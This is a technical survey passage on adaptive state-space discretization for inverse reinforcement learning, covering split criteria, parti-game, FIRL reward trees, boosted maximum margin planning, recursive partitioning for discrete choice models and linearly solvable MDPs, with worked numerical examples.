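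Methods that explore can still split the wrong cells. *Adaptive Discretization for Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces* (2019) warns that a naive rule may divide poor regions too finely and, when samples are noisy, good regions too coarsely. One precaution is to require more visits before splitting smaller cells. *Adaptive Discretization using Voronoi Trees for Continuous-Action POMDPs* (2022), which refines actions instead of states, splits a cell only when C·N ≥ 1/diam², where N is the number of visits, diam is the cell's diameter and C is a tuning constant. For square cells, halving the width quadruples the visits required and leaves each new cell with about a quarter of its parent's visits, so each further level takes about 16 times as much data.

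### Influence and variance

Munos and Moore (1999), in *Variable resolution discretization for high-accuracy solutions of optimal control problems*, studied how to choose splits when the reward and the dynamics are both known. They store the partition in a kd-trie, a tree whose root is the whole state space. Each split halves a box along one axis, and the boxes left unsplit are the cells. They store values at the corners of the cells. To find a value inside a cell, the method divides the cell into simplices (two triangles for a square, six tetrahedra for a cube) and interpolates between the corners of the simplex containing the point. In six dimensions, this uses seven corners instead of all 64.

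The first criteria for splitting look at one cell at a time. *Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies* (Jodogne and Piater, 2011) lists the average difference between corner values, the variance of those differences, and policy disagreement, which means that the best action differs between corners. All of them can waste cells. A value function may be steep across a region where the best action never changes, and splitting that region does not help the agent. Policy disagreement finds where the best action switches, but the position of the switch depends on values further along the path. If the cells there are too coarse, the rule will refine cells around the wrong boundary.

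In *Influence and Variance of a Markov Chain* (1999), Munos and Moore therefore measure how cells affect one another. Interpolation makes a deterministic problem look random. If an action lands 30% of the way from one corner to another, the solver treats it as a 70% chance of reaching the first and a 30% chance of reaching the second. With the policy fixed, the corners form a Markov chain. In a discrete-time version, the influence of point k on state s is

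I(k,s) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = k, starting from s),

the expected discounted number of visits to k. For a fixed policy, this is also the rate at which V(s) changes with the reward at k. If the influence is 5, an error of 0.1 in that reward shifts V(s) by 0.5.

The variance of the total reward from s satisfies an equation much like Bellman's:

σ²(s) = γ² Σ p(s′|s) σ²(s′) + Σ p(s′|s) [r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)]².

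When the real dynamics are deterministic, all of this variance comes from interpolation. Suppose an action lands halfway between a corner with value 10 and a corner with value 0. The solver records a value of 5 and, with γ near 1, a variance of at least 25. This high variance indicates that the true value may be far from 5.

The final criterion combines the two measures. Let D be the set of states where the best action is in doubt. The score is then

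σ(k) × Σ_{s in D} I(k,s),

which is high when the value at k is unreliable and also affects places where the agent has a decision to make. One forward sweep, started from all of D at once, gives the total influence of every point.

Munos and Moore compared criteria by plotting how close each policy came to optimal against the number of cells it used. The criteria that score each cell in isolation worked well on Car on the Hill, a two-dimensional problem much like Mountain Car. On harder problems they did no better than uniform grids, and only the criteria that account for other cells gave near-optimal control. This is discouraging for IRL because the scores that are easiest to compute from demonstrations also treat each cell in isolation.

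### Parti-game

*The Parti-game Algorithm for Variable Resolution Reinforcement Learning in Multidimensional State-spaces* (Moore and Atkeson, 1995) addresses the easier problem of reaching a known goal region by any route that works. The agent uses a simple local controller to head for a neighbouring cell, and it may get stuck on an obstacle.

Averaging over the points in a cell can mislead, as a maze of six cells shows. The robot can get into cell 6 from 65% of the points in cell 5, and into the goal cell from 91% of the points in cell 6. These averages give an expected 1/0.65 + 1/0.91 = 2.64 moves from cell 5 to the goal, fewer than the four moves of a safe detour. But a robot coming from cell 5 can enter cell 6 on the wrong side of a barrier, and then every attempt to move into the goal cell fails.

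Parti-game plans for the worst case instead. The number of moves from cell i to the goal is

J(i) = 1 + min over neighbours k of [ max of J(j) over outcomes j ], with J(goal) = 0,

where the outcomes are the cells in which the agent has actually ended up after aiming at k from i. It is as if an opponent moved the robot to the worst spot in its cell before every move. If the opponent can keep the robot from the goal for ever, J is infinite and the cell is a losing one.

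When the robot is in a losing cell, the algorithm finds every border between losing and non-losing cells and halves the cells on both sides along their longest axes. Any route from the robot to the goal has to cross such a border, so if a route exists, the cells there are too coarse to represent the gap it passes through. Splitting the robot's own cell may achieve nothing, since other losing cells can surround it.

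Moore and Atkeson compared parti-game with a version that refines every cell whenever the robot is in a losing one. On a two-dimensional maze, parti-game used 119 cells and the uniform version used 1,024. For a rod moving among obstacles in three dimensions, the numbers were 149 and 8,192. For a nine-jointed robot arm, parti-game used 85 cells and the uniform version ran out of memory. The amount of physical exploration differed less. On the four tasks that both versions finished, the uniform version took between 1.1 and 6.5 times as many steps. In a task much like Mountain Car, parti-game's small cells ended up in a line along the escape velocity, the boundary between states where the puck can get over the hill directly and states where it has to back up first.

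Munos and Moore's criteria require a known reward, and parti-game requires a known goal and assumes deterministic dynamics. IRL starts without the reward, so it can only apply these criteria to its current reward estimate. If that estimate is wrong, the set D and the losing border are also in the wrong places, and the method refines the wrong regions.

### Scoring a split against the demonstrations

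Held-out gain depends less on the current estimate. The procedure is to split a cell, refit, and measure how much better the new reward predicts demonstrations kept out of the fit. Refitting for every candidate is expensive, but the likelihood's gradient can supply a shortlist. Cut a cell into halves A and B, and let both keep the parent's reward. Without a penalty, the converged fit already matches the cell's total, so a surplus in one half equals the shortfall in the other:

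n_A − m_A = −(n_B − m_B),

where n counts demonstrated steps and m predicted ones. If drivers take 30 steps through a cell, all in its dry half, while the model expects 15 in each half, the mismatch is 15. One forward sweep on a planning grid finer than the reward cells gives the mismatch for every possible cut, and only the largest few need a refit.

Other methods place detail without splitting cells. Diffusion-wavelet methods rank functions by an overlap score, some basis-adaptation methods place their centres by K-means clustering, and tree boosting adds detail where planned and demonstrated paths differ.

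### A fork in the corridor

In this example, an 8 by 8 grid divides the unit square, and nine of its cells are open floor. A robot starts in one cell and moves up into a fork. It can then go left through a corridor of four cells to a door, or right through a corridor of three cells to another door. Crossing an ordinary cell gives a reward of −1, and there is no discounting because a run ends at either door. Twenty drivers steer the robot, taking five steps per cell, and all of them take the longer left corridor.

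The right corridor must therefore contain some extra cost c. If we count only the two direct routes, the maximum-entropy model gives

P(left) = e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e^(−3−c)) = 1 / (1 + e^(1−c)).

The probability that all 20 drivers go left is about four in a trillion if c = 0, 8% if c = 3 and 87% if c = 6. So the demonstrations show that the right corridor is bad and give a rough lower bound on how bad it is.

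They can't show which cells hold the extra cost, because P(left) is the same whether a puddle costing 6 is in the first cell, the same puddle is in the third cell, or each of the three cells has an extra cost of 2. A penalty on squared weights is lower for the even spread, because 2² + 2² + 2² is 12 and 6² is 36. Suppose the first fit has spread the cost evenly.

The visitation count is 100 steps in each of six cells: the start, the fork and the four cells of the left corridor. If the threshold is 100, the visitation criterion quarters all six, giving a grid of 82 cells with most of the new detail in the left corridor. Action disagreement refines the fork, where the best move changes from up to left. Under this fit it also marks the first right-hand cell, because going on becomes better than turning back two-thirds of the way across it. The position of that point depends on the even spread,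 and a puddle in one cell would move it.

Value variation selects the right-hand corridor, where the fitted value changes by 3 per cell, compared with 1 on the left. Quartering those cells gives zero held-out gain. It replaces three unknowns with twelve, but the likelihood is the same for any values that leave the total reward along the route unchanged, and the penalty smooths the new values out again. None of the criteria helps recover the reward inside this corridor, because no driver has provided any evidence about it.

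The regions with the most data are not necessarily the most informative. The drivers took 400 steps in the left corridor, but almost any sensible reward predicts the next step there. Most of what can be learned from the demonstrations comes from 20 choices at the fork.

The gap matters once the building changes. If someone opens a new door at the far end of the first right-hand cell, the fitted reward gives that route a total penalty of 3, compared with 4 for going left, so the planner takes it. If the puddle is in that cell, the true penalty is 7.

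### Asking for the missing demonstration

When passive data can't settle a split, the alternative is to ask the expert for a demonstration from a chosen starting point. Expected information gain says which starting point is worth most. For a start s₀ and existing demonstrations D, it is

EIG(s₀) = H(r|D) − E[ H(r|D,τ) ],

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the expectation is over the path τ that the expert might take from s₀.

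In the fork example, suppose the puddle's whole cost of 6 is in one of the three right-hand cells, each equally likely. If the robot starts at the boundary between the first and second of these cells, going on costs 2, or 8 if the puddle is ahead, and turning back costs 6, or 12 if the puddle is behind. One run from there gives, on average, about 0.63 of the 1.58 bits needed to identify the cell. Another run from the usual start gives none, because the expected choice at the fork is the same in all three cases.

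Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add a guarantee to this kind of query. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy is at most ε worse than the best one. The method keeps a probability distribution over rewards and labels each alternative to the policy's action in each state by whether it might be no better, better by less than ε(1 − γ), or better by at least that much. It then requests the demonstration expected to give the most information about these labels. A second version seeks information about the reward itself, and would keep investigating a bad region that the policy already avoids.

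The proof has two steps. First, while no policy meets the PAC condition, some state must offer at least a minimum amount of information. Second, the initial uncertainty is finite, so the queries must eventually succeed. The bound is too large to be useful in practice. For 64 states, four actions, γ = 0.95, ε = 1, δ = 0.1 and an expert whose noise parameter β is 1, it is about 390 billion demonstrations. It also grows with the square of the number of states, so it rises each time a cell is split.

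In experiments, the method needed far fewer queries. On 10 by 10 grids with two possible starting states, a version that weights each state by how often the policy visits it reached zero regret (no loss against the best policy) by 50 queries, each for a single action. It also met the PAC condition with ε and δ both at 0.1. The unweighted version did about as well as an older rule that queries the state with the highest risk of a large loss. On 8 by 8 grids with uniformly random starts, the older rule roughly matched the new ones.

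Bajgar and colleagues also found a problem with an earlier method that queried the states where the expert's predicted actions were most uncertain. In a grid with a "jail" that the agent cannot leave, all actions in the jail are equally good, so the prediction there always stays uncertain. The method queried the jail every time and learned nothing useful. A refinement rule based on the same uncertainty could likewise keep splitting a region where the choice of action makes no difference.

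All these experiments used finite grids, and the method selects queries without changing the partition. Using it for refinement would require a distribution over the rewards of the possible child cells, because a model with a single reward per cell cannot represent uncertainty about how reward varies within a cell.

### When to stop

Held-out likelihood is the most direct stopping rule if the test set consists of whole runs. Neighbouring steps of one run are so similar that a model trained on half of them will predict the other half too easily. At the fork, this rule correctly stops refinement early because every held-out driver also goes left, but the reward may still be inaccurate on the right.

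Requiring a minimum number of visits per cell protects against fitting noise. With a minimum of 25, each visited cell in the example can be split into quarters only once, provided its 100 steps divide evenly among them. The rule also leaves unvisited cells coarse, including any that the planned path enters. Splitting these cells helps only if a prior or a new demonstration can distinguish their children, so they are natural places to request new demonstrations.

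Bernstein and Shimkin stop splitting cells at a minimum size, and Nouri and Littman suggest a maximum tree depth. The minimum size that Bernstein and Shimkin derive is very conservative, so in practice the limit has to be set another way. If the reward changes by at most 1 per unit of distance and actions never move nearby states further apart, the minimum size is (1 − γ)²ε/4. At γ = 0.95 and ε = 1, that is 0.000625, and covering the unit square would take over 2.5 million cells.

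A complexity penalty lowers a model's score for each reward value it adds. Under the Bayesian information criterion, quartering a cell adds three values, so it must raise the training log-likelihood by more than 1.5 ln n, where n is the number of observations. It isn't obvious what n should be. Counting the 20 runs gives a threshold of 4.5, and counting their 600 steps gives 9.6. At c = 6, the 20 choices at the fork have a total log-likelihood of −0.13, so no split could gain more than 0.13 from them, which is too little to meet either threshold. The criterion's derivation also assumes that the data determine a single best set of values, which they don't in the right corridor, so the criterion is better for roughly limiting splits than for testing whether a particular split is justified.

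A computing budget stops refinement regardless of the fit, possibly before all the high-scoring cells have been split. In that case, the order of the splits determines what the reward can represent. A designer who ranked cells by visits alone will have used the budget on the left corridor.

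## Growing a reward tree from demonstrations

A method can also find its splits by first letting the reward vary freely, then splitting where the demonstrations required it to vary. FIRL, the algorithm in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010), does this. It solves for a reward with a separate value in every state, where the values vary as little within each current cell as the demonstrations permit. It then fits a tree to that reward, and the leaves become the next cells. Few other methods do anything similar. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) still described the literature on automatically learning compact reward structures as limited.

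FIRL works on a finite list of states, and the designer supplies a large collection of component features for it to split on. On a road these might be "in the left lane", "speed is at least 3" and "a police car is within two car lengths". Levine and colleagues' method joins the relevant ones with "and" to build the reward's features. A continuous quantity such as speed or distance enters only through thresholds, so the designer's list limits how fine the reward's resolution can be. If the list has thresholds at 2 and 3 metres, for example, FIRL can't place a boundary at 2.4.

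### The quadratic programme

Each round starts from a set of cells, and the first round has one cell that covers everything. The unknowns are a reward R(s) and a value V(s) for every state s. Let φ(s) be the cell containing s, and R̄(φ) the average of R over cell φ. FIRL chooses R and V to minimise

(1/|S|) Σ_s [R(s) − R̄(φ(s))]² + w · (average over pairs of neighbouring cells of Δ(φ,φ′) · |R̄(φ) − R̄(φ′)|)

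subject to three sets of constraints:

1. V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) for every demonstrated state and action (s,a).
2. V(s) ≥ R(s) + γ Σ p(s′|s,b) V(s′) + ε for every other action b in a demonstrated state.
3. V(s) ≥ R(s) + γ Σ p(s′|s,b) V(s′) for every action b in the remaining states.

The squared term penalises variation inside a cell. The second term, which has a very small weight w, pulls the averages of different cells together so that unnecessary cells get equal rewards and can merge. The factor Δ makes this pull strongest between cells that are close together in the tree. The margin ε rules out the all-zero reward. Its size is arbitrary because doubling it just doubles the rewards.

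The objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear, so a standard solver finds the optimum without solving a separate forward problem. However, V is defined slightly loosely, because the maximum in the Bellman equation makes it a non-convex constraint. Constraint 3 only requires V to be at least the value of every option, so V can be too high in states the expert never visited.

With deterministic transitions, this does little harm. Constraint 1 ties each demonstrated state's value to that of the next state along the path, and an inflated value elsewhere only raises the estimated value of actions the expert rejected, which still rank below the expert's choice. With random transitions, a demonstrated action may lead to a state missing from the recording, and an inflated value there makes the expert's action look better than it is. The same can happen when a recording ends early.

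The programme has two unknowns per state, which makes 4,800 for a room of 2,400 squares and about 17 million for the robot whose state includes heading and speeds. FIRL refines only the reward, so it needs the full list of states in every round.

### From reward to tree

Once the solver has produced R, FIRL fits a regression tree to it. It starts with all states in one group, tries every component feature as a yes-or-no split, and keeps the one that most reduces the sum of squared differences between R and the group averages. It then splits each of the two resulting groups in the same way. Afterwards it prunes the tree to a smaller subtree if that can be done without a significant loss of fit. The remaining leaves are the cells for the next round. FIRL regrows the tree from the root each round, so it keeps an old split only if that split is still useful for fitting the new R.

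In an example small enough to work through by hand, a car is in the left or right lane and drives slow or fast, which gives four states. At each step the driver can carry on, change speed or change lane. The only demonstration starts slow in the right lane, moves to the left lane, speeds up and stays there. Let γ = 0.9 and ε = 9, so a demonstrated move must lead to a state worth at least 9/0.9 = 10 more than any alternative. In this example, the tree grows one level deeper in each round.

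| State | Reward, round 1 | Reward, round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left lane, fast | 10 | 10 |
| Left lane, slow | 0 | 0 |
| Right lane, slow | −1 | −10 |
| Right lane, fast | −10 | −10 |

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect the driver's choices, so the table sets "left, slow" to 0. Speeding up in the left lane must be worth 10 more than staying slow, which gives the first row. The driver could have reached the fast left lane just as quickly by speeding up before changing lanes, so "right, fast" has to be 10 worse than "left, slow". Waiting one more step in "right, slow" delays reaching the fast left lane, which already loses 0.9 × 10 = 9, so a reward of −1 brings the total loss to the required 10.

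In round 1, the squared differences from the overall average add up to 200.75. Splitting by lane removes 110.25 of that. Splitting by speed removes only 0.25, because one speed group contains a good state and a bad one, the other contains two middling states, and the two groups have nearly the same average. The tree splits by lane and stops at one level.

Round 2 penalises variation only within a lane. The left lane must still keep its gap of 10 between fast and slow, but "right, slow" can now drop to −10 without penalty, which makes the reward the same at both speeds in the right lane. The small second term keeps that reward at about −10 rather than lower. The new tree again splits by lane, then splits only the left lane by speed. In round 3 the squared term is zero, so FIRL stops with three cells: 10 for left and fast, 0 for left and slow, and −10 for anywhere on the right.

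If the first tree had gone down two levels, it would also have split the right lane, for a gain of 40.5. The variation behind that gain came from forcing everything towards a single average, and it disappeared when the programme was re-solved after the coarse split. Re-solving can therefore save cells, which is a decent argument for growing the tree one level at a time.

As with the right-hand corridor at the fork, the demonstration does not fully determine the reward. If roadworks close the left lane, the recovered reward is the same for driving fast and slow in the right lane, but only because FIRL favors a flat reward, which needs fewer cells.

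FIRL also assumes that every action the expert demonstrates is optimal. If the driver dawdles for one extra step in the slow left lane, both dawdling and speeding up count as demonstrated there, so constraint 1 makes slow and fast equally valuable. Constraint 2 still requires fast to be worth 10 more, so the programme as written has no solution. Levine, Popović and Koltun later switched to a probabilistic model of the expert in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*. Choi and Kim kept the conjunctions but put a probability distribution over them in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and their method beat FIRL in later tests.

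### The highway experiment

Levine and colleagues tested FIRL on a simulated highway with two kinds of expert. Both like to drive fast, but the "lawful" driver does not speed in the right lane, and the "outlaw" does not speed near police cars. Each rule is a conjunction, which suits FIRL. Many of the component features were irrelevant to both rules.

In the table, misprediction is the share of actions the learned policy gets wrong, and feature distance is the gap between the policy's feature expectations and the expert's. MMP stands for maximum margin planning, and the three boosted rows are versions of it that build extra features.

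| Method | Lawful: misprediction | Feature distance | Average speed | Outlaw: misprediction | Feature distance | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.410 | 0% | 0 | 2.375 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 | 24.2% | 0.027 | 2.376 |
| Boosted MMP, started from a speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 | 24.8% | 0.073 | 2.538 |
| Boosted MMP, started from a lane feature | 25.6% | 0.086 | 1.503 | 25.6% | 0.067 | 1.795 |
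| Boosted MMP | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 | 26.7% | 0.090 | 1.056 |
| MMP | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 | 27.2% | 0.096 | 1.056 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 | 39.3% | 0.164 | 1.055 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 | 41.4% | 0.184 | 1.053 |

FIRL mispredicts 22.9% of the lawful driver's actions and MMP 27.0%, a modest difference. The gap is much larger in the other columns. FIRL's car drives at nearly the expert's speed. The boosted MMP car, like the MMP one, goes a short distance, slows to speed 1 and stays there, so its average speed is barely above a random policy's. A few wrong actions in the wrong places can ruin a whole drive. But FIRL still gets more than a fifth of actions wrong, probably in part because many choices hardly matter, such as whether to change lane now or a moment later.

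Average speed can also be misleading. The boosted version that started from a speed feature matches the lawful expert's average speed of 2.410 exactly, while FIRL does not, but in the videos its car sometimes speeds in the right lane. When this version imitates the outlaw, it often speeds near police cars.

This comparison covers only one environment, chosen by FIRL's inventors, who also tuned the competing method. They did try a variety of settings for that method, and they gave the speed-started version a feature they already knew was relevant.

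### Boosting as a rival

Boosted maximum margin planning, which Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues introduced in 2007, adds detail to the reward function based on mistakes in the planned paths.

1. Fit a reward to the current features by maximum margin planning.
2. Find the best path under that reward, after adding a bonus for straying from the expert. The bonus makes the planner look for rivals that come uncomfortably close to beating the expert.
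3. Label the states on the planner's path positive and those on the expert's path negative.
4. Train a classifier, here a decision tree of fixed depth, to tell the two groups apart. Its output becomes a new feature, and the next round can give that feature a cost.

This puts detail where the planner goes but the expert did not, which are the places that visit counts from the demonstrations miss. The trees in the highway test were five levels deep, easily enough to express "fast and in the right lane", so lack of expressive power doesn't explain the failure.

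Levine and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that plain boosting starts from a reward that uses all the supplied features, and on the highway the irrelevant ones dominate it before boosting adds its first new feature. Starting from a single feature avoids this and helped, but not enough. The second is that the classifiers are trained on only two paths, the expert's and the planner's, whereas FIRL's programme has a constraint for every action in every state. Two drives differ in many incidental ways. If one passed more cars on the left, for example, a classifier can separate them by that difference just as well as by the rule the expert was following.

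Levine and colleagues offer the second reason as an intuition and leave a theoretical comparison to future work. The intuition is plausible, but looking at the whole state space also makes FIRL computationally demanding. Boosting only needs a planner that returns a path, which might be available for a map far too large to write out as a quadratic programme.

### Splitting on behaviour instead of reward

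Economists estimate rewards from behaviour using dynamic discrete choice models. *A Data-Driven State Aggregation Approach for Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Geng, Nassif and Manzanares, 2023) treats this as the same task as inverse reinforcement learning, and groups states by clustering. *A Recursive Partitioning Approach for Dynamic Discrete Choice Models in High-Dimensional Settings* (Barzegary and Yoganarasimhan, 2023) grows a tree instead, and finishes it before estimating any reward.

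The method divides the state into two parts, X and Q. X holds a few variables that the researcher understands, such as the price of a subscription. Q holds many variables that might matter, such as how often a customer uses each function of the software. The tree splits only on Q. Its cells then act as one extra categorical variable alongside X, and any standard method can estimate the reward.

Refitting the reward for every possible split would be too slow, so Barzegary and Yoganarasimhan count instead. Let N(x,π,j) be how often agents with known variables x in cell π choose option j, and N(x,π) how often they are there at all. The first part of the score is

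F_choice = Σ N(x,π,j) · log[ N(x,π,j) / N(x,π) ],

which is the log-likelihood of the choices if each cell simply predicts its own observed frequencies. Suppose a cell has 100 observations, all with the same x, and agents choose to replace a machine in 50 of them. The cell contributes 100 · log 0.5 = −69.3. A split that separates them into 40 replacements out of 50 and 10 out of 50 raises this to −50.0, a gain of 19.3. Nobody has had to solve a Bellman equation.

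The second part does the same for transitions:

F_move = Σ N(x,π,j,x′,π′) · log[ N(x,π,j,x′,π′) / (N(x,π,j) · N(x′,π′)) ],

where (x′,π′) is where the agent ends up. Without the last factor, smaller cells would look worse simply because they are harder to hit. The total score is F_choice + λF_move. At each step the algorithm tries every variable and threshold in every cell and makes the split that raises the total most. With ten variables of ten values each, that is at most 90 candidates per cell, compared with ten billion combinations of the variables.

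#### What "perfect" means

Barzegary and Yoganarasimhan call a discretization perfect if, for given x, any two points in the same cell have the same probabilities of each choice, of moving elsewhere, and of being reached. They prove that their algorithm stops if and only if it has found a perfect discretization. The definition does not directly involve reward. Two places with the same reward but different best actions must go in different cells, so the tree can need far more cells than the reward has values. In a room where position matters, hardly any two points have identical transitions, so a perfect discretization with a manageable number of cells may not exist. Barzegary and Yoganarasimhan accept that in such cases their method can only approach a perfect discretization.

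The proof requires that λ > 0, that the reward can take any value for each choice in each combination of x and cell, and that there is enough data for observed frequencies to equal true probabilities. With finite data, almost any split looks slightly useful by chance, so the algorithm needs the usual stopping limits, which can be chosen using held-out data.

It also assumes that any remaining pattern shows up, at least partly, in a single split. This assumption fails for a checkerboard, such as a square where agents replace the machine 80% of the time in two diagonally opposite quadrants and 20% of the time in the other two. Every vertical or horizontal cut leaves a 50% replacement rate on both sides and gains nothing, so the algorithm stops at one cell. Two levels of cuts together would gain the same 19.3 per 100 observations as before.

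FIRL's regression tree is also greedy, and it could plausibly face a checkerboard. If heavy traffic prevents lane changes on the four-state road, a driver who speeds up on the left and slows down on the right gives rewards of 5, −5, 5 and −5, down the rows of the earlier table. The rewards average zero in both lanes and at both speeds, so splitting on either lane or speed alone gains nothing. The usual remedy is to let the tree grow a few levels anyway and prune it afterwards. A designer who suspects that a particular combination matters can also supply it as a feature.

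#### The simulations

Both tests use a problem that John Rust introduced in 1987, in which a manager decides each period whether to replace a bus engine. Maintenance costs rise with mileage, and the true coefficient here is −0.2. The first test adds ten variables, two of which matter and divide the buses into four true cells. For each of 12 scenarios, Barzegary and Yoganarasimhan ran 100 simulations of 400 buses over 100 periods. These are the average estimates of the coefficient for the four scenarios in which a bus stays in its cell half the time and otherwise moves to the next.

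| What differs between the true cells | 1 cell allowed | 2 cells | 4 cells | 6 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost and mileage | −0.123 | −0.182 | −0.199 | −0.199 |
| Replacement cost only | −0.170 | −0.096 | −0.201 | −0.201 |
| Mileage only | −0.174 | −0.236 | −0.200 | −0.200 |
| Neither | −0.199 | −0.199 | −0.198 | −0.198 |

Four cells recover the coefficient almost perfectly, and using six does not hurt the estimate with this much data. Ignoring the extra variables can cause large errors, such as 38% in the first row. The second column matters most for coarse-to-fine work because, in two of the four scenarios, two cells gave a worse estimate than one. The likelihood improves with every split, but the parameter estimates can move away from the true values before they move towards them, so nobody should interpret the reward from an early stage.

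The second test varies the weight on transitions, using 30 extra variables, ten of them relevant, and 15 true cells. With 100 buses over 100 periods, when movement between cells was regular and mileage depended on the cell, a tree built from choices alone found 1.39 of the true cells on average. With a relative weight of 2 on transitions, it found 10.30. Quadrupling the number of periods raised the average for choices alone only to 3.62. This suggests that transitions could also help in IRL, where recordings always contain them but most split criteria ignore them. But when movement was random and mileage did not depend on the cell, transitions contained almost no information about the cells, and a tree with a weight of 100 on transitions found none of the true ones.

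Barzegary and Yoganarasimhan recommend choosing the weight by a held-out score. This seems less sound than the rest of the method, because the weight is part of the score, so each setting is scored by a different formula. In the scenario with random movement, differing mileage and 400 periods, a weight of 0 scored better than a weight of 0.5, even though it found only 4.16 true cells compared with 7.36. They rightly caution that such counts ignore how good the unmatched cells are, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss.

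The method is meant for companies that sell software by subscription and have tens of thousands of customers. The evidence so far comes from simulated buses, where the simulation is built so that a small perfect discretization exists. For real data, the paper suggests repeating the analysis on 80% of the observations to see whether the cells and estimates remain stable, and checking predictions against field experiments.

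### Diagonals, instability and jumps

Both trees split on one supplied variable at a time, so their cells have sides parallel to the axes. Many sensible preferences have slanted boundaries. For a driver who keeps two seconds behind the car in front, the boundary is the line where distance equals twice the speed. To approximate the diagonal of a unit square, a tree can cut the square into n vertical strips and cut each strip once across. This takes 2n leaves and misplaces 1/(4n) of the area, so reducing the error to 1% takes 50 leaves, whereas one slanted cut would need only two. The best remedy is to supply the right variable, in this case distance divided by speed, so that one threshold is enough. If the right variable isn't known, the tree can search over weighted sums of variables, but the search takes much longer and the resulting rules are harder to read.

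Greedy trees are also unstable. If two candidate first splits are almost tied, one more demonstration can reverse their order and change everything below the root. The new tree may predict behaviour about as well as the old one while implying quite different goals for the expert. Averaging many trees, as random forests do, makes the predictions steadier. FIRL's constraints are linear in R and V together, so the average of several rewards that satisfy them also satisfies them. This would work for trees grown from different subsets of the component features, but not necessarily for trees grown from different subsets of the demonstrations. In both cases, the average is no longer a short list of rules, which was much of the reason for growing a tree.

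Finally, the reward jumps at every cell edge. If one side of a line pays 10 more than the other, a planner will happily park a robot a millimetre inside the better cell, although the line's position may owe more to the designer's list of thresholds than to anything the expert did. Inside a cell the reward is flat, so a planner that follows slopes gets no guidance at all. A soft split cures both problems. It replaces the question "is x at least t?" with a weight

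1 / (1 + exp(−(x − t)/τ)),

which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 around the threshold. With τ = 0.1 metres, the weight is 0.5 at the threshold and 0.88 twenty centimetres beyond it. Each leaf's reward then counts in proportion to the product of the weights along its branch. The width τ is one more thing to choose or fit, and because the reward now changes smoothly with t, an optimiser can slide the thresholds themselves towards better positions instead of picking them from a list.

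## Moving smooth basis functions towards the demonstrations

A soft split lets an optimiser adjust a tree's thresholds continuously. OptVA, the adaptive method in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2010), uses no cells. It represents the value function with a few smooth basis functions, then moves and reshapes them to fit the demonstrations. It refines only the value function, then computes the reward from it with a formula that is available because the method is restricted to linearly solvable MDPs.

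### Linearly solvable MDPs

This literature uses costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. The value function v(x) is therefore the expected total cost from state x under the best policy, so lower values are better.

In an ordinary MDP, the agent picks from a list of actions. In the class that Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, introduced, it chooses the probabilities of the next state directly. Each state has a cost q(x) and passive dynamics p(x′|x), the probabilities of each next state if the agent does nothing. The agent can replace these with other probabilities u(x′|x), as long as it doesn't make an impossible move possible, but it pays for the change. One step costs

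q(x) + Σ u(x′|x) log[ u(x′|x) / p(x′|x) ].

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when u equals p and positive otherwise.

Todorov's simplest example is a coin toss in which heads costs 1 and tails costs nothing. Leaving a fair coin alone costs 0.5 on average. Forcing tails every time costs log 2, or 0.69. The best compromise is a 27% chance of heads, which costs 0.27 for the heads and 0.11 for biasing the coin, or 0.38 in total.

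The general solution uses the desirability z(x) = exp(−v(x)), which is high where the future cost is low. Let G(x) = Σ p(x′|x) z(x′) be the expected desirability of the next state under the passive dynamics. The control cost plus the expected future cost then equals

KL( u ‖ pz/G ) − log G(x).

The first term is never negative, and it is zero when u equals pz/G. The optimal policy is therefore

π*(x′|x) = p(x′|x) z(x′) / G(x).

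This leaves v(x) = q(x) − log G(x), or equivalently

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) Σ p(x′|x) z(x′).

This is the Bellman equation, and it is linear in z because it no longer includes a search over actions. If the task ends at a goal, solving one linear system gives z. Todorov equates this to half a step of policy iteration. With discounted costs the equation is no longer linear, but the optimal policy keeps the same form.

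### OptV: fitting the value function first

OptV, the basic version of the method, starts from observed transitions, each from a state to the next one. They need not form complete paths. The optimal policy gives the probability of each transition, so the negative log-likelihood, leaving out a term that doesn't depend on v, is

L(v) = Σ a(x) v(x) + Σ b(x) log Σ p(x′|x) exp(−v(x′)),

where a(x) is the number of transitions that end in x and b(x) the number that start there. The first sum is linear in v. The second adds up log-sum-exp functions, which are convex, with positive weights. L is therefore convex, so any minimum the optimiser finds is a global one. Dvijotham and Todorov also tried fitting z directly, which is not a convex problem, and found it slower and prone to local minima.

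The derivative of L with respect to v(x) is the number of observed arrivals in x minus the number expected under the current policy. If there are more arrivals than expected, v(x) goes down. This resembles the maximum-entropy gradient, but each prediction covers only one step from a recorded state instead of a whole path, so OptV never solves the forward problem during fitting.

Suppose a robot in a doorway would drift left or right with equal probability, but it goes left in 15 of 20 recorded transitions. If no other transitions involve the two next states, the fit makes the left one three times as desirable, so v is lower on the left by log 3, or about 1.1.

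Once the fit has produced v, the cost follows from the Bellman equation:

q(x) = v(x) + log Σ p(x′|x) exp(−v(x′)).

If the task never ends and the agent minimises average cost, one has to add the average cost to the right-hand side. One can't determine this constant from the transitions, but it is the same in every state and doesn't affect behaviour.

Apart from that constant, the policy determines the cost uniquely, which is unusual in IRL. The model's control cost has a fixed form and scale, so doubling the state cost q changes the balance between the two and therefore the behaviour. q also depends only on the present state, which rules out potential-based additions. This uniqueness depends on the assumed control cost. If the expert's real control cost has a different scale, the formula still returns a single answer, but an incorrect one.

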